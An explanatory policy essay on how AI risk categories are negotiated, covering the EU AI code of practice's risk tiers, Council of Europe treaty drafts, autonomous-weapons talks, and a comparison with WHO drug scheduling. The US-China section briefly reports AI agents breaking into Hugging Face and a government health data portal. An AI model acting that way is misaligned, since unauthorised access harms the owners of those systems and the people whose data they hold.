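The best legal argument for the move comes from the act's definition of systemic risk, which must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A weak model gives little help with a biological weapon, but it can discriminate against job applicants as well as a strong one can. The drafters later called this requirement the "core component" of the definition, in a statement published with the final text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. But they were discussing how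 many companies the rules should cover, so the remark doesn't show why they moved discrimination.

The same definition mentions negative effects on fundamental rights. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights organisation CDT, adds that the act's preamble gives harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risk. In 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), groups that took part in the drafting warned that a small company building a product on someone else's model needs to know about the model's biases, but the provider could refuse to share information about an optional risk it had not selected.

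Seven members of Parliament, all of whom had led work on the act for their political groups or committees, also objected in a letter to the Commission in March 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They argued that the negotiators had never meant to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, also objected to a "complex maze of additional narrowing criteria", as DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025) reports. Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at MLex, reported that the signatories considered any hierarchy of systemic risks contrary to the act. The second draft had already separated "selected" risks from "additional" ones, but discrimination had been on the stricter list until March.

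Companies wanted different things. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, objected in its comments, *EU AI Act*, to the risks selected in both the first and third drafts. It welcomed regular updates to the code because they would let companies focus on more immediate concerns instead of predicting the technology years ahead. Twelve digital industry associations complained instead about the burden of reporting and called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

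Fortune (2025) reported that American AI companies had recently stepped up their lobbying against parts of the act. The timing alone is weak evidence that they caused the change to discrimination, since the drafters were receiving hundreds of comments from every side and had their own legal argument for it. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, the two members who chair Parliament's working group on the act later acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had shaped the drafting, but still thought the result balanced the demands of industry and civil society.

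### What happens to a risk that is not on the list

The drafters restored part of what the critics wanted. Under the final text, a signatory must compile a list of possible systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The text gives examples that the company has to draw on, including discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. The company then checks each risk against three essential characteristics:

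- It is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact can spread at scale through the products built on the model.

For example, the provider of a model used by thousands of recruitment programs has to consider discrimination, a risk that clearly spreads through other products. But the provider may conclude that much weaker models show the same bias, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. If so, it doesn't have to write risk scenarios, set limits or add safeguards for that risk. It must explain in a report to the AI Office how it reached that conclusion, and the Office can disagree.

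Providers have no such option for the four named risks. A provider that considers its model useless to weapon makers still has to analyse that risk. It can save work only by showing that the model is as safe as an earlier one that qualifies as a "safe reference model". Any model on the market before the code's publication can qualify, provided the provider knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

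### Companies set their own tiers

For each of the four named risks, a signatory must define risk tiers, which work like the capability thresholds in the companies' existing frameworks. Samwald and colleagues require tiers to be measurable and to refer to what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so a company whose model passes its highest tier must add another. For risks outside the list, a company may use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

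The code contains no figures for risk tiers, so each company sets its own. Suppose two companies run the same trial, and each finds that its model raises novices' success at a harmless stand-in for weapons work by 20 percentage points. If the first company set its tier at 10 points and the second set its tier at 30, only the first must apply the safeguards it planned for that level. Both tiers are measurable and refer to capabilities. The second company must justify why the risk below 30 points is acceptable, with a margin for error, but it doesn't have to use the first company's figure.

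The drafters had considered stricter rules in their second draft, which called for tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible, and for companies to follow any AI Office guidance on what level of risk was unacceptable. The final provision on tiers has neither requirement. It is more demanding in another respect, because it no longer lets companies define tiers by harmful scenarios or expected harm alone, which are harder to test. Experts agree so little on the numbers that a common scale in 2025 would have involved a lot of guesswork, but without one, the AI Office has to judge each company's tiers separately.

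### Who signed

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the code's rules on copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer had signed.

Meta still has to meet the act's duties, and xAI has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Enforcement began only two months ago, so there is little evidence of how strictly the office will judge a company's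 tiers or its reasons for leaving a risk out.

The Commission also runs a taskforce of signatories. At its third meeting, members discussed how to identify harmful manipulation and how to forecast when models will reach higher tiers, possibly by pooling several companies' estimates, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Pooled estimates would be more useful if the companies defined their tiers the same way.

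### How much of the drafters' classification survived?

If the first draft is the experts' starting position, most of their list survived. Four of its six risks are still mandatory under their own names, automated research is partly covered by another entry, and whether discrimination is covered depends on the provider's judgement. The final list is also broader than some companies' own. OpenAI's framework leaves out persuasion, and Anthropic's had no cyber threshold in July 2026, but both companies signed the code, which requires tiers for manipulation and cyberattacks.

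The criterion survived in form, since companies must test what a model can do and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended. But the company also decides how much risk is acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues thought regulators had the most legitimacy to make that value judgement.

The code's requirements match the danger fairly well. A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must normally let independent evaluators test the model. California's law requires neither. A signatory must also protect a model's weights against theft, unless the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

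The code's weakest point is revision. Each company must reassess its own framework at least once a year, but the experts who wrote the code cannot amend it. They asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. The AI Office can encourage updates, but according to the third draft's preamble, signatories would still have to sign them, so a company could decline to cover a newly mandatory risk.

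The drafters also wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. In July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the compute threshold. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, make it easier for companies to contest their classification, or explore thresholds that take capabilities into account.

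## What have states agreed when they negotiate AI categories with one another?

States have agreed on very few AI categories. The one treaty on AI in general is not yet in force, and it doesn't sort systems into levels of risk. Governments have agreed on the elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on whether it should be binding. No government appears to have proposed a specific capability threshold for frontier AI in an international negotiation.

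The final text may not show whether negotiators deleted a missing category or nobody proposed it, so it is necessary to check the early drafts. Only a deletion is evidence about what governments will refuse, because a category that nobody proposed might have been accepted.

### A treaty that began with risk levels

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It lets non-member countries such as the United States and Japan join some of its negotiations. Its Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), made up of government appointees, finished its advice on an AI treaty in December 2021.

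The Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022) recommended using clear, concrete and objective criteria to sort AI systems into classes such as "low risk", "high risk" and "unacceptable risk", based on their risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also recommended that states should be able to suspend or ban uses in the highest class, and should consider doing the same for research and development.

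It also advised that the treaty should not set "any detailed technical parameters". The committee therefore never asked for compute limits or tests of whether AI can help with weapons, so their absence from the final treaty doesn't show that governments would have refused them.

The chair of the negotiations turned the advice into a procedure in June 2022. Under the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), it would have worked as follows:

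1. Each state adopts a method for assessing risk, using a model in the treaty's appendix.
2. The method identifies systems that pose "significant" risk. Their developers and users must reduce the risk and keep records of how they did it.
3. If a system poses "unacceptable" risk and no other measure would help, the state can suspend or ban it.
4. An independent national authority supervises all this.

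The draft also banned three practices outright. Public authorities could not use biometrics to identify people, sort them into groups or infer their emotions. Nobody could use social scoring to decide who got essential services if this led to certain kinds of unfair treatment. The third ban covered other uses by public authorities that were incompatible with the core values of democratic societies. These bans went further than CAHAI, which had written only that biometrics and social scoring "may require particular attention" and had allowed for legitimate exceptions.

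The weakest part of the draft was the appendix, which was supposed to contain the model for assessing risk but had only the words "Under development". According to a separate Council of Europe outline, the method belonged in an annex because states could then revise it more easily. They would not have had to ratify each revision, but they would have had to adopt it unanimously, so any one state could have blocked it.

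### How the levels disappeared

The risk levels and the list of bans were gone by January 2023. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had a single article on a "risk and impact management framework" in their place. According to *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI*, the revised draft let each country's authorities decide which moratoria and bans were necessary.

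The chair prepared this version before the negotiators' first reading, so comparing only the drafts that came out of the later readings would miss the most important change. By then the chair had presumably heard what governments would not accept, which would make this an example of the anticipation described earlier.

In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted the final treaty, a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

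| | CAHAI's advice, 2021 | Chair's draft, June 2022 | Final treaty, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | several, such as low, high and unacceptable | "significant" and "unacceptable" | none |
| Prohibited uses | states should be able to ban them | three practices banned | each state assesses whether it needs a ban |
| Method for assessing risk | clear and objective criteria | common model in an appendix | each state's own |
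| Private companies | covered | covered | each state chooses how to address them |
| National security | left open | no general exemption | states need not apply the treaty |
| National defence | excluded | excluded | excluded |

Article 16 of the final treaty serves the purpose intended for the risk levels by requiring each state to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems. The measures must be "graduated and differentiated, as appropriate", and must take account of the severity and probability of harm. They must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Each state must also assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban.

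Suppose police in two countries use software marketed as detecting lies from a suspect's face. The chair's draft would have required both countries to ban it. Under Article 16, one country can assess the software and ban it, the other can assess it and decide that a training course for officers is enough, and both will have complied with the treaty.

The criterion partly survived, because the measures still depend on risk. But no boundary remains to compare with the committee's, because a state can have five levels of risk or none. Stoyanova reviewed the available negotiating documents in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, including in the risk-based approach.

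A likely reason the risk levels were dropped is that the EU was still negotiating the categories of its own AI Act and had little interest in a treaty that fixed different ones. Countries outside Europe had no such categories and may not have wanted any. There was a decent argument against the ban on biometrics, which had no exceptions and could have covered an automatic passport gate. But that was a reason to add exceptions, and it doesn't explain why the risk levels were dropped too.

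The negotiating committee kept a version of the common method for assessing risk, but only as guidance that no state has to follow. It adopted this guidance in November 2024, six months after the treaty.

### Companies and national security

Both of the chair's early drafts covered AI systems run by public authorities and by companies, but the January 2023 version was already softer on companies. In areas such as health, housing and employment, it required states to ensure that companies' use of AI complied with domestic law and any applicable international law, which mostly meant enforcing rules they already had.

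The final treaty fully covers public authorities and companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, each state must address the risks, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Journalists who followed the talks reported that the United States had pushed to limit the treaty to the public sector.

Three parties or signatories have declared how they will cover companies under the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to companies. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it doesn't specify. The EU will apply the obligations through the AI Act. If the EU narrows the act's high-risk category, as it did in 2026, it will probably also do less under the treaty.

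This choice resembles a reservation, except that the treaty itself offers it. A company that screens job applicants in several countries could face the treaty's full obligations in one country and a voluntary code in another.

States had little room to negotiate the exclusion of national defence, because the Council of Europe's founding statute keeps defence outside its work. CAHAI had left the treatment of national security open, and the chair's draft allowed states to limit only some individual rights on security grounds, such as the right to have a person review a decision. Under the final treaty, states do not have to apply any of the obligations to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. An intelligence service that uses face recognition to look for spies may therefore be exempt, while a police force that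 uses the same program to look for burglars is covered.

The final treaty also excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. CAHAI had wanted governments to consider bans at that stage. The exclusion matters more for frontier models now than it did in 2021, because some of the incidents in 2026 happened while companies were still testing their models.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

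In late October 2026, the Dutch database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories to the treaty. The states included the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026.

Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that the treaty enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Fifteen member states have signed individually, but the treaty still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.

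The treaty still imposes no duties on anyone more than two years after it opened for signature. Governments have been slow to ratify it even though it contains no risk levels or bans, which is weak evidence that strict categories were not the only thing holding them back.

### What makes a weapon autonomous?

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its separate protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Governments have discussed a protocol on autonomous weapons for more than a decade and have spent much of that time debating what "autonomous weapons" means.

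Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons systems in the usual way, as systems that can select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. A drone is not autonomous in this sense if a remote operator chooses the target and decides to fire, and a weapon can be autonomous without using AI.

The Israeli-made Harpy shows why exact wording matters. It is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead, which its crew launches towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles there, sometimes for hours, and when it detects a radar signal of the right kind, it dives into the source without anyone approving the strike.

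| Term | Reading that includes the Harpy | Reading that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Select | to pick the individual radar | to choose the kind of target, which the crew did before launch |
| Engage | to dive into the radar | to launch the weapon |
| Lethal | able to kill people, such as the radar's operators | designed to kill people |
| Without human control | nobody steps in after launch | nobody set limits on area, time or targets |

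Engineers could agree about everything the Harpy does and still disagree about whether it is a lethal autonomous weapon, because the category depends on how much of the decision a human should make. That is a moral and legal question, so the category is even harder to settle by measurement than the companies' capability thresholds.

The American military's directive defines autonomous weapons by whether they can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't mention control. A commander can exercise judgment before launch, by studying where the civilian radars are, while control suggests that someone can still intervene afterwards. The use of a Harpy can therefore meet a requirement for human judgment without meeting one for human control.

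China proposed a much narrower definition in 2018. It listed five characteristics, including that humans cannot stop the weapon once it has started and that the weapon learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. The Harpy doesn't learn, so it would not qualify. Hardly any existing weapon would, so states that supported a ban on that category would give up almost nothing.

A broad definition, by contrast, covers weapons that few people want to ban. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a human would be too slow. These guns also select and engage targets, so a broad definition would include them.

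The usual solution is to define the category broadly and ban only part of it. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under that proposal, the Harpy would be legal within limits if it searched a small area near the front for half an hour. If it searched a whole region for hours, and the region contained civilian airport radars, it might be unpredictable enough to be banned. The same weapon can therefore fall into either tier depending on how an army uses it, much as software can under the AI Act.

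### From principles to agreed elements

The CCW's group of governmental experts has met since 2017. Its members are called experts but speak for their governments, so anything it produces has already been negotiated. No independent scientific body has classified autonomous weapons for states to accept or reject.

In 2019 the group agreed on guiding principles, which put international law first and keep humans responsible for the use of these weapons. The principles do not distinguish one weapon from another. In 2023 the parties to the convention asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding.

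A working text from November 2024 described autonomous weapons as ones that identify or select a target, and then engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. Adding "identify" matters for the Harpy, which attacks radars. Its makers or users could claim that the crew selected the target by choosing to attack radars in general, but not that the crew identified the particular radar. The text still used "lethal", which some governments wanted to drop because a weapon that destroys vehicles or equipment can raise the same problems.

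In September 2026 the group reached consensus on a set of elements, again without deciding on their legal nature. These go further than the 2019 principles because they are meant to be used in drafting an instrument. The group works by consensus, so no participating government, including Russia, the United States and Israel, objected strongly enough to block them.

Governments found it easier to agree on what rules about autonomous weapons might contain than on whether to be bound by them. This is somewhat encouraging for the category, but a government has less reason to fight over a definition when it doesn't know what duties will follow. It may well reopen the question when negotiating a binding protocol, because a single word could then decide whether its army has to give up a weapon.

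### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules within a fairly short time.

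The conference ended on 21 November without that decision. It gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

The 2023 mandate covered elements of an instrument, while the new one covers the instrument itself. Both left its legal nature open, and the new one also requires consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026, but the earliest realistic date is now 2028.

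Press accounts disagree about who is to blame. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that Russian opposition weakened the result and that, according to diplomats, Russian objections to the rules of procedure had led the conference to cancel some formal sessions. It also reports that the United States, Russia and Israel all opposed the proposal for binding rules. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that advocates of a treaty blame Russia and the United States. Consensus decisions leave no record of votes, so outsiders can't easily tell whether one government's objection decided the matter or several governments were content to let Russia object for them.

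Their official positions over the years are clearer. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* quotes the American delegation at the previous Review Conference, in December 2021, as preferring a non-binding text that would help clarify what international law requires and promote standards of responsible behaviour. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and in December 2024 it was one of three countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons, which 166 supported. Israel has stressed the possible military and humanitarian advantages of autonomy. On the other side, the Swiss delegation, speaking also for Germany, complained in 2021 that some countries were abusing the consensus rule.

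One argument against a new treaty is that existing law already covers these weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. An army that uses a weapon whose behaviour it can't predict may already be breaking those rules. Supporters of a treaty reply that the rules assume someone can foresee what an attack will do, and that it is unclear who is responsible when nobody could. A specific protocol would also be easier to apply than a general duty of precaution, because an army could check in advance whether a weapon is allowed.

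Under a two-thirds rule, 86 of the convention's 128 parties could have started the negotiations, so the roughly 100 supporters would have been enough if at least 86 of them are parties. (Consensus rules have similarly blocked the listing of some hazardous chemicals.) But a CCW protocol binds only the states that consent to it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate and then declined to join. Governments that block a protocol seem to care about more than their own legal duties, perhaps because a widely accepted ban would make their weapons harder to sell and to defend in public.

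The supporters could also leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves, as other governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Such a treaty could keep a broad category and strong duties because the most reluctant states would not be negotiating it, but those states would not be bound by it either. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the mine ban. Supporters of the mine treaty think it has made the weapon less acceptable even among countries outside it. That may be harder to repeat for autonomous weapons, since a soldier can recognise a mine but can't tell by looking at a drone whether it picked its own target.

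In 1995 the parties to the CCW agreed to a binding ban on blinding lasers, a new kind of weapon that no army had yet used widely. The ban covered only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so lasers that may blind someone by accident, such as range-finders, stayed legal. An equally narrow definition of autonomous weapons might win consensus, but a wording like China's would leave out the Harpy and nearly everything else in use.

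### A call for thresholds that nobody has set

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the UN on 21 September. It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, and asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026).

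The Call does not specify those thresholds and is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Twenty-two leaders had endorsed it at launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, and the companies with the most capable models are nearly all American or Chinese.

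Still, the idea differs from the laws described so far because crossing a threshold would have a mild consequence, a meeting of governments. A government might accept a rough capability threshold for calling a meeting that it would never accept for banning a model, just as Governor Newsom accepted California's compute threshold once its consequences were milder.

Even to call a meeting, someone must decide that a model has crossed a threshold. If the new institution had used OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, governments would have met in September to discuss Astra, but no cyber capability would have led to a meeting under Anthropic's policy as it stood in July, which had no cyber threshold. The institution would need its own definitions, and either its own tests or access to the companies' results.

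The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a plausible source for the definitions, though its mandate leaves out military AI and limits it to summarising existing research in reports that are relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. It published its first thematic brief on the day of the Call. The brief deals with AI safety and the risk of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

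The UN panel is therefore roughly as independent as IARC's working groups, but it doesn't sort anything into classes. IARC is non-prescriptive too, but California can base its warnings on IARC's groups. The panel could also classify evidence without exceeding its mandate, for instance by grading how strongly the evidence shows that current models help novices with biological weapons. States would then have an expert classification to accept, weaken or refuse. Until one exists, nobody can say how states would respond to it. Researchers have drafted frontier AI treaties that include thresholds, but governments have not negotiated over those drafts.

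### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, have discussed it since late 2023. In 2024 an American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally views any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

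China had some reason to be suspicious, since the United States was restricting its access to AI chips at the time. A capability threshold is also awkward for whichever country is behind. If the leading country has already passed the threshold, a freeze would preserve its lead, and an agreement without a freeze would give the country behind little.

The two governments did reach one agreement, in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This category is based on use, so neither side had to measure or reveal what its models could do. The official wording concerned only the decision to use the weapons, although the Los Angeles Times describes the agreement as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. An AI system that analyses radar data and warns of an incoming attack would be compatible with the official wording, even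 if a president had only minutes to check its warning.

Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House and the Chinese government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. They match closely, but the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but here it is President Trump's preferred name for AI, so it doesn't limit the channel to such systems.

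Neither text defines an incident. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

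The two thresholds would give different results for a breach in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company. Triolo's threshold would have required the United States to tell China about it. Chan's probably would not have, because nobody was hurt and no essential service stopped. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. That incident might not meet either threshold, since the portal was in neither the United States nor China and the breach did no comparable damage.

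Unlike a capability threshold, an incident threshold applies only after something has gone wrong. Governments therefore do not have to measure what models can do. But an incident threshold would not have required OpenAI or the United States to report that Astra had become capable of such attacks.

Triolo added that both governments would need to make their own companies report serious incidents before agreeing on when to tell each other. The United States has no general federal rule requiring such reports. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is far too long for a hotline.

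The US and China had planned their next exchange for November 2026, or "by" November in the American version. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that month that the dialogue now existed and that the two sides were still setting up the channel. He expected them to share practices for testing advanced models before release. By late November there seemed to be no public report that the exchange had taken place, and neither government had published a threshold for using the channel.

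## How often do governments follow scientific advice on scheduling drugs?

Unlike AI negotiations so far, drug control has an expert committee whose proposals governments have to accept or reject. WHO assesses how dangerous a drug is, and a commission of 53 states then decides whether to put it on one of the treaty lists, called schedules. All drugs on the same schedule carry the same controls.

In March 2020, March 2025 and March 2026, governments accepted WHO's advice on all 21 drugs it proposed to control. When WHO proposed changes for cannabis, they accepted one of its nine recommendations.

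### How a drug gets onto a schedule

Two treaties contain the schedules that matter here. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 mainly covers opium, coca, cannabis and related drugs such as heroin. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 covers drugs such as LSD, MDMA and amphetamines. Lohman and Barrett (2020), in *Scheduling medicines as controlled substances*, describe a procedure that is broadly the same under both:

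1. A government or WHO notifies the UN Secretary-General that a schedule may need to change.
2. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a panel of independent scientists, reviews the evidence on abuse, harm and medical use.
3. WHO sends its recommendation to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs (CND). The UN's Economic and Social Council elects the commission's 53 member states.
4. The commission decides, by vote if necessary.
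5. The decision binds the parties to the treaty, including those with no seat on the commission. The Economic and Social Council can overturn it but never has.

The two treaties differ in what the experts must find and how many governments must agree:

| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | similar abuse and ill effects to a drug already listed, or convertible into one | likelihood of abuse, seriousness of the public health problem, usefulness in medicine |
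| Votes needed | simple majority (27 if everyone votes) | two thirds (36) |
| Role of WHO's findings | the commission can reject a recommendation but can't make a different change | decisive on medical and scientific matters |
| Other factors | none listed | economic, social, legal, administrative and others |

The two conventions also number their schedules differently. The 1971 convention runs from Schedule I, the strictest, to Schedule IV, the lightest. The 1961 convention applies its full controls to Schedule I and its lightest to Schedule III, while its Schedule IV is a subset of Schedule I for especially dangerous drugs with little medical value.

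Lohman and Barrett call the system undemocratic because 27 governments can impose duties on about 180 parties. Around 70 countries don't have a permanent mission in Vienna, where the commission meets. A state that loses a vote under the 1961 convention can't opt out of the listing, so expert advice that wins a bare majority has much more force than it would under a consensus rule.

Under the 1961 convention, the drugs commission can change the schedules only in accordance with WHO's recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2020), which set out how EU members should vote on cannabis. A government that dislikes a recommendation can try to vote it down, but if it wants a different change, it has to persuade WHO's experts.

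### Twenty-one out of twenty-one

In March 2020, the commission accepted all twelve of WHO's proposals, including those on four synthetic cannabinoids (chemicals that imitate the effects of cannabis) and two relatives of the opioid fentanyl (WHO, 2020). It accepted proposals on six more drugs in March 2025 (WHO, 2025) and three in March 2026 (WHO, 2026).

Nobody seems to have published a count over a longer period, and these three sessions may not be typical. Adding the four cannabis recommendations that went to a vote in December 2020 lowers the acceptance rate from 100% to 88% (22 of 25), and adding all nine cannabis recommendations lowers it to 73%.

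Most of the 21 were also easy cases. Nineteen were new psychoactive substances, which mostly come from clandestine laboratories and have no recognised medical use. Several were nitazenes, potent synthetic opioids that have caused many deaths, and no government has a nitazene industry to protect.

The other two, etizolam and carisoprodol, are medicines with legitimate users. Both went into Schedule IV of the 1971 convention, which has the lightest controls. They are better evidence that WHO's advice influences governments, but there are only two of them.

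The system is fast when nobody objects. The expert committee met in October 2025, and the commission acted on its advice less than five months later. Speed matters because the treaties list drugs by name and don't automatically cover others with the same effect, so a chemist who alters a molecule can force WHO to start another review.

### Cannabis

Governments put cannabis in both Schedule I and Schedule IV of the 1961 convention, alongside heroin. *WHO's first scientific review of medicinal Cannabis*, by Riboulet-Zemouli and Krawitz, argues that no formal scientific review supported this. WHO had called in the 1950s for an end to the medical use of cannabis, but it relied on anecdotes and on sources such as police reports from apartheid South Africa. Riboulet-Zemouli and Krawitz are not neutral, since they favour medical access and followed WHO's later review of cannabis as observers for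 a non-governmental organisation. However, Canada's delegation also called that review the expert committee's first ever scientific assessment of cannabis.

WHO finished its review of cannabis in late 2018. It found that cannabis can cause dependence and that long-term use is associated with anxiety, depression and psychosis. But the evidence didn't show cannabis to be as harmful as heroin or the other drugs in Schedule IV, and several countries had approved cannabis preparations for conditions such as epilepsy and nausea from chemotherapy. WHO therefore recommended taking cannabis out of Schedule IV and leaving it in Schedule I.

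It sent this advice to governments in January 2019, together with proposals for the other substances in the plant. In March 2020 the commission postponed its decision until December, citing the complexity of the recommendations (UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Changes in the scope of control of substances* (2020) records the reasons). Governments therefore took more than 22 months over cannabis. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Draft report* (2020) gives the votes of 2 December:

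| WHO's recommendation | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV of the 1961 convention | 27 | 25 | 1 | accepted |
| Add THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, to Schedule I of the 1961 convention | 23 | 28 | 2 | rejected |
| Delete the separate entry for cannabis extracts and tinctures from Schedule I | 24 | 27 | 2 | rejected |
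| Add a footnote that frees cannabidiol preparations with at most 0.2% THC from control | 6 | 43 | 4 | rejected |

Governments never voted on the other five proposals. One, that pure cannabidiol should stay off the schedules, did not need a vote. Three depended on the THC proposal and lapsed when it failed. The last would have moved certain medicines containing THC to the least restrictive schedule, and governments had agreed in advance to treat it as rejected if the THC proposal failed.

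Sources count the recommendations differently. *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances*, a statement by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), lists eight because it leaves out the earlier advice on pure cannabidiol. The European Commission groups them into six. The acceptance rate is 13% by UNODC's count, 17% by the Commission's, 11% including the cannabidiol advice, and 25% counting only the recommendations that went to a vote.

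The THC proposal also needed more votes than the table suggests. Moving THC meant adding it to the 1961 convention, which takes a simple majority, and deleting it from the 1971 convention, which takes two thirds. If only the addition passed, both treaties would cover THC under different rules, so governments agreed beforehand that a failed deletion would cancel the addition. WHO therefore needed 36 votes to move THC, and the vote to add it to the 1961 convention got only 23.

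### What the opponents objected to

The successful recommendation changed very little, because cannabis stayed in Schedule I and governments still have to control it much as before. Britain, Canada and the EU all stressed this when they explained their votes, according to CND Blog's *CND 63rd Session Reconvened* (2020), a rough transcript by civil-society observers. Even so, the recommendation would have failed on a 26–26 tie if one supporter had voted against it.

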